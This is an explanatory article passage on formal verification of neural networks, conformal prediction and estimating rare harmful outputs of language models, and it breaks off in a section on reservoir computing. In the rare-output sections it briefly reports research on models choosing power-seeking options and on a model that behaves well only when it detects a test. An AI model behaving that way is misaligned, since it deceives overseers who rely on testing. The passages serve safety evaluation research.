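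Many verifiers store this kind of information in shapes called *zonotopes*, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses to follow sets of inputs through a network. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a fixed number plus multiples of unknowns that several neurons share. Here the plus neuron's value is 0.25 + 0.5x, give or take 0.25, and the minus neuron's is 0.25 − 0.5x, give or take 0.25. The x terms cancel when the two are added, leaving 0.5, give or take 0.5, so the output is between 0 and 1. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the zonotope must contain every true output, so if the whole shape is within a limit, the network's output is too. The shape may also contain values that the network never produces, which can prevent a verifier from proving a true claim.

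### Exact answers and their cost

Once we know whether each ReLU is on or off, a network is a set of linear equations, and a standard procedure called the *simplex method* can efficiently check whether any input breaks a linear limit. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a program can't check them one by one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended the simplex method so that it rarely has to separate these cases. Their program lets a ReLU's input and output disagree for a while and then repairs the disagreement. The equations in their worked example are those of the absolute-value network, and the question is whether any input from 0 to 1 gives an output from 0.5 to 1. Reluplex starts with every quantity at 0 and proceeds as follows:

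1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and raises the plus neuron's result to 0.5 to match.
2. The plus neuron now gives 0.5 for an input of 0, which no ReLU does, so Reluplex raises the neuron's input to 0.5.
3. The plus neuron's input has to equal x, so x also becomes 0.5.
4. The minus neuron's input has to equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. The neuron's result is still 0, as it should be.

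Every condition now holds, so x = 0.5 is an answer. Reluplex found it without checking the on and off cases of each neuron separately. In harder problems, it splits a ReLU into these two cases only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

Improvements like these are unlikely to make every problem easy. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input makes a network's output break a limit is *NP-complete*. Running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly shows whether it breaks the limit, but no known method finds a counterexample quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

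The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle is to make each of several statements true or false so that every clause on a list holds, such as "A or B or not C". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" is 1 − C. One ReLU is then enough to evaluate the clause:

clause = 1 − relu(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and further ReLUs force each input to be very close to 0 or 1. The output can then reach or nearly reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, including ones that no known method has solved. Ordinary networks may be much easier to verify than these artificial ones.

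### Advice for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might not have fitted on certified aircraft hardware. Developers replaced the table with 45 networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: carry on, turn weakly left, turn strongly left, turn weakly right or turn strongly right.

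Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but distances and angles vary continuously, so faults could lie between the tested cases. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise carrying on in two kinds of situation where the other aircraft is directly ahead. These proofs averaged 11 minutes per network for one kind and 5 minutes for the other. Checking another claim, about distant and much slower aircraft, took nearly three hours per network, and the checks on four of the 45 networks ran out of time.

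Reluplex also found a fault in one network. When the vertical separation was large and the network had previously advised a weak left turn, it was supposed to either repeat that advice or advise carrying on, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

Another failure turned out to be a mistake in the claim being checked. Katz and colleagues had assumed that carrying on should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers then decided this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when that advice was to turn. A verifier can only check the claim it is given, and here experts on a small, well-defined system had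 written one that did not match what they wanted.

### Bounds with branching

The most successful verifiers now calculate bounds first and split cases only where the bounds are too loose. For example, a network that computes relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5) returns 0 for negative inputs, x for inputs from 0 to 0.5, and 0.5 for anything larger. If x is between −1 and 1, the maximum output is 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.

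Linear relaxation does better but still isn't exact. The line (x + 1)/2 lies above the first ReLU, as before. The network subtracts the second ReLU, so an upper bound on the output needs a line below it. Any line α(x − 0.5) will do if α is between 0 and 1. The output is then at most

(x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

With α = 0, the largest value of this expression is 1, and with α = 1 it is 1.5. The best choice is α = 0.5, which gives 0.75 whatever x is.

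The verifier closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem according to whether the second ReLU is on. If it is off, x is at most 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5. If it is on, the output is x − (x − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5. Both cases give an upper bound of 0.5, which is the true maximum.

α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose development is led by a team at the University of Illinois, works roughly this way. CROWN is its method for passing linear bounds through a network. The α part adjusts the slopes of the lines by gradient steps, and the β part accounts for the splits when it recalculates the bounds. Graphics processors make these calculations fast enough to handle many cases. If the verifier can't settle a claim within its time limit, it reports the result as unknown.

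### What current verifiers can handle

In a yearly competition, verifiers attempt the same set of problems on comparable hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a claim and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 problems (about 94%) by proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that tries a quick attack and then one round of bounds solved 1,551.

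The networks varied enormously in size:

| Network | Weights | Inputs that the claims cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Boxes around reworded versions of a sentence |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Photographs with each pixel value changed by up to 1/255 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Photographs with one to 150,528 pixel values changed |

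The 94% success rate doesn't mean that verifiers can handle most networks in use, because 1,080 of the 3,373 problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers and only 18 concern VGGNet16. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, since a claim about one changed pixel may be easy to verify even in a huge network. Transformers, the design behind language models, are hard to verify for their size. The ones in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

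Developers can make networks easier to certify by training them for it, but they pay for this in accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained image classifiers with recent methods of this kind and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. These are his results for the narrower of two designs:

| Photographs | Permitted change per pixel value | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
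|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

A wider network for the first task classified more images correctly (85.4%), but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60.3%. For another 14.3%, it found neither a proof nor a counterexample in time. Some of those images may well have been safe, so 60.3% is a lower limit on the network's robustness.

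A verifier may be wrong even when it reports a proof. One tool in the competition gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, another gave 58, and the winner gave one. To catch such errors, the organisers included problems with known answers, such as networks built from logic puzzles much like those in Katz and colleagues' proof. Rounding also causes trouble, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. When an output is extremely close to a limit, the answer can depend on which software runs the network. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

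These methods are still far from proving limits on a language model's output. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified some claims about attention, the step that moves information between words, in GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. In the second layer, for perturbations of 0.001, a new method certified 47.9% of one type of claim, while CROWN certified only 0.2%. The new method is a clear advance, but these claims concern one step near the start of a 2019 model, not the text it produces.

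### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing a network's internal calculations by changing how people use the network. A program makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the label that the network gives most often. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This procedure is called the *smoothed classifier*.

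Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far someone can move the photograph without changing the smoothed classifier's label. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let p₁ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p₂ the probability of the second most common. Then the label stays the same within a radius of

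R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, where a fraction p of the area under the curve lies to the left. Since p₂ can't be more than 1 − p₁, the radius is at least σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁). If σ is 0.5 and p₁ is at least 0.99, the radius is at least 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

Moving the photograph also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. A move of distance r shifts the cloud by r/σ standard deviations, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A probability of 0.99 that a noisy copy gets the original label corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, and in the worst case the move reduces this to 2.33 − r/σ. With σ = 0.5, this reaches zero when r is about 1.16. The probability may then have fallen to 50%, and another label could be equally likely.

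This certificate is probabilistic because nobody can calculate p₁ exactly. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the usual procedure, which estimates p₁ from random samples. Suppose the network gives all 688 noisy copies the same label. If p₁ were below 0.99, this would happen less than once in 1,000 attempts, so the program can issue the certificate with 99.9% confidence. The remaining doubt is whether the samples were misleading. If p₁ is at least 0.99, the guarantee covers every picture within the radius, including the worst one an attacker could find.

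The method needs only the network's answers, so it works for networks that are too large for other verifiers. Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence was feasible on that dataset. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network, and each answer requires running the network many times. The radius is also small. A distance of 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet picture, changes each value by 0.003, which is less than one step of brightness. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

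### Proofs that use an explanation

Certificates around single photographs don't show how accurate a network is overall. Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs for small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. In their main experiment, they trained 151 of these networks with different random seeds, using lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, which allow about 17 million possible lists.

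All the networks used much the same mechanism. Attention gives each number in the list a weight, which is about 3.4 times as large for each increase of 1, so the largest number usually dominates. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights. Proofs that used more of this explanation were much shorter:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
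|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof leaves the program far fewer cases to check. With this simple design, a network that is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers must also be right on the lists that mix them. The third proof needs even fewer cases because attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

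The shortest proofs gave looser bounds because they had to assume the worst case for small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. Proofs of the same type tended to give tighter bounds for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

Assuming that errors combine in the worst possible way can quickly make a bound too pessimistic. Gross and colleagues simplified four tables of weights separately. The errors were small, but their worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was useless. Large networks multiply many more such tables together. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to give up worst-case proofs here and estimate how errors typically combine.

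Later work extended the method to slightly harder tasks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a way to test explanations, since a vague or false one won't support a short proof with a useful bound. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have obtained meaningful bounds for networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and related algebraic operations. More detailed explanations again gave better bounds. But people wrote these proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. It explores crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but have features that extend across several layers, as a more convenient starting point.

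### Claims that nobody can write down

Even a faster verifier would need the claim stated as a formula, such as "no pixel value changes by more than 1/255", and "the picture shows a pedestrian" isn't one. Developers would like to certify that a network recognises every pedestrian, but they usually have to settle for certifying its output under small changes to particular photographs. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movements, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

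Distribution shift is especially hard to describe in this way because developers often don't know how future inputs will differ. Another set of problems partly addresses this with a second network that generates slanted versions of handwritten digits. A verifier can then certify that a classifier correctly classifies every digit the generator produces within a certain range. Slanting is a more realistic change than arbitrary adjustments to pixels. But the certificate depends on how accurately the generator represents the shift, and it covers only a type of shift that someone anticipated.

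Proofs about the sentence classifiers have a similar weakness. Researchers wrote variations of a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine, and converted each into a point described by 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the points and used verifiers to try to prove that the classifier treats every point in the box the same way. Another user's wording of the same question may fall outside the box, where the proof would not apply.

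A proof about a network may also leave out the result that people care about. Katz and colleagues proved limits on the advice that ACAS Xu gives, but not that aircraft following it would avoid each other, which would require a mathematical description of how the aircraft move. Some problems in the competition include a description of this kind. For instance, one team wanted to prove that a network keeps a small drone stable, so it represented the drone's motion with a second small network. The proof then applies to the real drone only as far as the second network describes its motion correctly.

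### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others propose extending this approach to powerful AI systems in general. Developers would need a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would provide evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proposal would hold AI systems to safety standards at least as strict as those society already demands of comparable critical infrastructure. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that a system is safe before use, instead of leaving others to find its dangers.

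Critics doubt that anyone can supply the necessary parts. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, names two criticisms as the most substantial: an essay by Andrew Dickson on the limits of formal verification, and a talk in which Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the method overrated. One commenter on the post called it "risible" to claim that researchers will find sound bounds tight enough to be useful, or that they will be able to specify and verify any nontrivial safety property. The commenter approved of monitoring AI systems while they run, but thought this would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee.

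The point about monitoring seems mistaken, because a guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and monitoring could reveal when it no longer is. The doubt about tight bounds is better supported, since the best verifiers still struggle with small transformers, and the errors in Gross and colleagues' proofs grew uncontrollably in single-layer networks. Defenders answer that the proposal also allows verifiers that don't produce a complete formal proof. This makes the proposal easier to carry out, but a developer who relies on weaker evidence gets a weaker guarantee than the one promised.

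Another commenter on the post asked how anyone could calculate sound bounds on human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. The commenter also asked how much economically valuable work would remain if such systems were used only for tasks where formal verification is possible. Faster computers would not resolve this objection, because verification would still require a formal definition of manipulation and a reliable mathematical model of the people who might be manipulated.

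The proposal looks much more realistic where engineers already have the formulas. In one set of competition problems, networks predict how to run a power grid, and the claims to be checked are that the predictions stay within set limits of known rules, such as that the power entering each junction must balance the power leaving it. Software is another promising case, since a program's possible actions are easier to define than a person's. One sceptical reader of the defence thought that much of the plan was at a very early stage, but that AI systems could help make ordinary software more secure.

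## Statistical guarantees that treat the network as a black box

Nobody can write a formula for "the picture shows a pedestrian", but people can label some pictures and count how often a network gets them wrong. With the right procedure, these counts give a guarantee about new pictures without looking inside the network. The guarantee is weaker than a certificate, because it puts an upper bound on how often the network fails instead of ruling failure out. It also assumes that the new pictures come from the same source as the labelled ones.

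### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, *split conformal prediction*. For an image classifier and a 10% error target, it works as follows:

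1. The developer holds out 99 labelled pictures that the network did not see in training.
2. For each picture, a program calculates a score: 1 minus the confidence that the network gave to the right label. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
3. The program sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new picture, the program outputs every label whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

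With a cutoff of 0.85, the set includes every label with at least 15% confidence. If the network gives a picture 67% for cat, 24% for dog and 9% for rabbit, the output is "cat or dog". If it gives 97% for cat, the output is just "cat". With n held-out cases and an error target α, the cutoff is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest score. For 99 cases and a 10% target, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th score.

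To prove the guarantee, we rank the new picture's score for its right label, which nobody knows yet, together with the 99 others. If the order of the cases carries no information, this score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. Leaving ties aside, the right label is in the set exactly when its score is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100.

The assumption that the order carries no information is called *exchangeability*. Independent random draws from one source satisfy it. If the 99 pictures came from an old camera and the new one comes from its replacement, the new score may well tend to be higher than the others, and the proof fails.

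The proof holds even if the network is inaccurate. If its scores were random noise, the set would still contain the right label 90% of the time, but with ten classes it would contain nine labels on average. A better network produces smaller sets at the same error rate.

### What the 90% does not cover

The share of sets that contain the right answer is called the *coverage*. The promised 90% is an average over all the held-out samples the developer might have drawn, but the developer draws only one. With 99 cases, the coverage on future pictures will usually be between 84% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which narrows the range to 88–92%.

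The 90% coverage is also an average over people. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, the overall coverage is exactly 90%. A developer can prevent this by calculating a separate cutoff for each group, but has to know which groups matter and have enough held-out cases from each.

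A patient would prefer a guarantee about their own x-ray, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact one is impossible without assumptions about the source of the data. When inputs include continuous measurements, no held-out case is likely to match the new one exactly, so the data can't rule out that this patient is an exception. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that any method with such a guarantee would have to output a set that excludes too little to be useful.

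The guarantee also does not hold under distribution shift. Coverage can fall even if the inputs stay the same and only the way people run the model changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models, including on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, under 12 settings that combined three number formats for the weights with four temperatures. The target coverage was 90%, and the models in use had compressed weights and a temperature of 0.5. Calculating the cutoff under that same setting gave average coverage of 90.2%, while calculating it under the other settings gave an average of 63.9% and a worst case of 50.8%.

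This can happen with the cat picture. At a cutoff of 0.85 and a temperature of 1, the set includes "dog", which has 24% confidence. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles every logit, which raises the confidence in "cat" to 87% and lowers the confidence in "dog" below the 15% needed for inclusion. If the animal is a dog, the set no longer contains the right answer, although the network's weights and its ranking of the labels have not changed.

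Doula and Mühlhäuser found that other mismatches did little harm or raised coverage above the target, so a developer can't apply a standard correction. One safe option is to calculate a cutoff for each setting tested and use the largest. This preserves the guarantee in those settings but makes the prediction sets larger.

### Adjusting to changing data

If the right answers arrive soon after the predictions, a program can keep correcting the cutoff. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) proposes changing the error target after every prediction. For a long-run error rate of 10%, the rule is

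next target = current target + γ × (0.1 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the target by 0.009, which makes the next set larger. A success raises the target by 0.001, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The target can't drift far. If it falls to zero, the program outputs every possible answer and cannot miss, and if it rises to 1, the program outputs an empty set and must miss. The steps up and down must therefore nearly balance over time, which requires about one miss in ten. With γ = 0.01 and a starting target of 0.1, the share of misses over 10,000 predictions must be within one percentage point of 10%, however the data change.

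This guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it holds only on average over the long run. The misses may cluster just after a sudden change, when a warning would be most useful. The method suits forecasts that people can soon check, such as those of stock-market volatility and election-night results in the 2021 experiments. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), added COVID-19 case counts. A hospital that waits months for a confirmed diagnosis would get its corrections too late.

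### Sets of words and filtered answers

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so its prediction sets can be very large. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) used 3,000 held-out samples and a 90% coverage target. The program added tokens to each set, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passed a cutoff, which came out at 0.9847. Coverage was 91.2%, which met the target, but the sets contained 847 tokens on average, with a median of 612, too many for most people to use.

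Whole answers are harder still to guarantee, because nobody can score every possible text. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) proposed deleting doubtful claims from a single answer instead of listing many answers. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, a program splits the answer into separate claims, and a second model scores how likely each one is to be true.

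Suppose four claims score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the third is false. Deleting everything that scores 0.6 or less leaves only true claims, so this question gets a cutoff of 0.6. The developer repeats this for 99 questions with known answers and takes the 90th smallest cutoff. If the program keeps only the claims in a new answer that score above that cutoff, there is at least a 90% chance that none of them is false. The proof is the same as before, with cutoffs in place of scores.

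An answer also contains no false claims if the program has deleted everything in it. In tests on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often left answers with little or no content. The guarantee also failed when the new questions differed from the held-out ones. Small models that check whether a reference text supports a claim did at least as well at scoring as large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

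Another approach samples several answers, groups them by meaning, as in semantic entropy, and outputs a set of groups. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) points out an upper limit on this approach's coverage. If the model's samples include a correct answer for only 75% of questions, no selection from those samples can reach 90% coverage.

Developers can also make guarantees for groups of questions. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) suggests grouping medical questions by field or by the source of the data, so that the stated chance of a correct answer holds within each group. This is probably the most useful kind of guarantee available here, since an average that includes dermatology is of little use to a cardiologist.

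### What a clean test record proves

Conformal prediction suits tasks where people can tolerate fairly frequent errors. To guarantee an error rate of at most one in a million, a developer would need at least 999,999 held-out cases. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if the prediction set includes every possible answer.

The same difficulty affects ordinary testing. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

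(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03%, or 300 failures per million uses. To lower the limit to one per million, a developer would need three million clean tests.

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or zero. The limit is valid only if the tests are independent random draws from the inputs that the model will receive and if the testers notice every failure. Ten thousand variations on a few prompts provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent draws would.

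Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 daily failures.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that once produced a harmless answer may later produce a harmful one. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured the probability that each test query produces a given harmful output. They then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger collection of queries.

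The forecast relies on the highest probabilities rising in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. In practice, a program calculates −log(−log p) for each query's probability p, fits a straight line relating the ten highest values to the logarithm of how rare they are, and extends the line.

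To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling many answers. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time.

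The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A developer can't tell in advance which forecasts these will be, so the method works better as an early warning than as a safety limit.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a revealing keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers. Another experiment forecast how often models given different instructions would choose bad options, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points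 when no tested instruction had made the model favour the bad option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

Unlike the 3/n rule, this method has no guarantee, because the straight line might bend beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues tested it on collections at most 1,000 times larger than the test set and did not study distribution shift. Attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, so the queries in use may become riskier than the test queries.

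### Estimating rare outputs from the internals

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used the network's internals to estimate probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. Such small probabilities matter partly because of distribution shift. If no input is more than 1,000 times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most 1,000 times the rate in testing, so a rate of one in a billion on a very broad mixture of test inputs would mean at most one in a million in use. Wu and Hilton suggest that such a mixture might also expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

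They studied transformers with one, two and four layers and random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would get the highest logit. They found the true frequencies by running about 4.3 billion inputs, and chose tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have missed the chosen token.

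Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the search. If a program draws certain inputs 10,000 times as often as they normally occur, and 1% of its draws produce the token, the estimate is 1% divided by 10,000, or one in a million. One method chooses each word of the input separately, while the other changes one word at a time and accounts for how words interact.

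A third method works without finding such an input. Suppose a token appears only when two parts of the model's internal activity are both unusually high, and each is high about once in 10,000 inputs. If the two are independent, both will be high about once in 100 million inputs. In 65,536 runs, each part will be high six or seven times, but probably never both at once. The method splits the activity just before the output into these two parts and combines every recorded first part with every recorded second part, which yields about 4.3 billion artificial cases.

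The table shows the typical factor by which each method's estimates differed from the truth, calculated from the squared errors that Wu and Hilton report:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Recombined internal activity | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Search, words chosen separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Search, one word changed at a time | 6 | 6 | 5 |

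The search methods were the most accurate, but they fail when nobody can find an input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen result, but the probability of that result is easy to estimate by treating the results as random. The recombination method was less accurate because the two parts of the activity are not really independent, and using more samples did not fix this.

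The figures in the table are also optimistic. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to true frequencies, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). The search methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method's estimates were too high.

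Parulekar and Liu added a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the program keeps the patterns of internal activity that come closest to producing the token, then varies them to find closer ones. The staged method's estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but more scattered. When the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, recombination did better because its errors were mostly overestimates, so a developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

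The new method depends on a simplified statistical description of the model's activity, and some of its worst underestimates occurred where that description was wrong. Both studies were also limited to single tokens and models of at most four layers. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions in the world, which are much harder to define and estimate.

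## How a reservoir computer works and what has been explained

Large networks are hard to analyse partly because training changes all their weights. In a *reservoir computer*, training sets only the weights of the last layer. The other weights are usually random numbers that never change. *Stability Analysis of Reservoir Computers Dynamics via Lyapunov Functions* (Shirin, Klickstein and Sorrentino, 2019) notes that this makes reservoir computers easier to analyse than networks in which training changes every connection. Mathematicians have explained part of how reservoir computers work, in some cases with proofs.

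### A network with one trained layer

A reservoir computer is a *recurrent* network, meaning its neurons pass their results back to one another at the next time step. Its activity at any moment, called its *state*, therefore depends on earlier inputs as well as the latest one. This makes the network suited to data that arrive in sequence, such as speech or weather readings.

Recurrent networks are difficult to train by gradient descent. *An introduction to reservoir computing* (te Vrugt, 2025) gives two reasons: a gradual change in the weights can suddenly alter the network's whole behaviour, and the program has to run the network for some time to measure the effect of each change. Herbert Jaeger avoided both problems in 2001 with the *echo state network*, which keeps the recurrent connections fixed and trains only the output layer. In 2002, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues published the *liquid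 state machine*, a similar system that they had developed independently and that imitates the electrical pulses of biological neurons. Researchers later grouped both under the name reservoir computing.

A reservoir computer leaves the deeper weights untrained, although developers normally train every layer for good reason. In 2005 Schiller and Steil noticed that the usual training of recurrent networks mainly changed the output weights, while the deeper weights changed slowly. *Reservoir Computing* (Grezes, 2025) treats this observation as the main justification for the design. The reservoir doesn't have to be a network. Researchers have classified data by feeding them mechanically into a bucket of water and recording the ripples.

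In the usual design, two equations describe the whole system:

new state = tanh(A × old state + W × input + b)

output = V × new state

The state is a list with one number per neuron. A holds the weights between neurons, W the weights from the inputs, and b one constant per neuron. The S-shaped tanh function keeps every number in the state between −1 and 1. V holds the weights of the output layer, or *readout*. A reservoir with 500 neurons, three inputs and three outputs has 250,000 weights in A and 1,500 in W, all random. Training sets only the 1,500 weights in V.

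### Training as one regression

Because A, W and b are fixed, the training data produce the same states whatever the readout is. A program runs the reservoir through the data once and records every state. It then chooses the readout weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + α × (sum of squared readout weights)

The α term discourages large weights, which would fit noise in the training data. Statisticians call this *ridge regression*, and its solution is a formula:

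V = Y Rᵀ (R Rᵀ + αI)⁻¹

The columns of R are the recorded states, the columns of Y are the correct outputs, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a reservoir has a single neuron, whose state was 0.2 when the correct output was 1, and 0.4 when the correct output was 2. The formula becomes

V = (0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2) ÷ (0.2² + 0.4² + α) = 1 ÷ (0.2 + α)

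With α = 0 the weight is 5, which fits both examples exactly. With α = 0.05 it is 4.

For any α above zero, exactly one set of readout weights is best. It doesn't depend on random starting weights for the readout or on the order in which the program processes the recorded states. The weights that gradient descent finds for an ordinary network depend on both, which is a large part of the network's learning opacity.

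### From one neuron to the Lorenz system

A single neuron is enough to forecast a series that alternates between 1 and −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, this neuron has no tanh:

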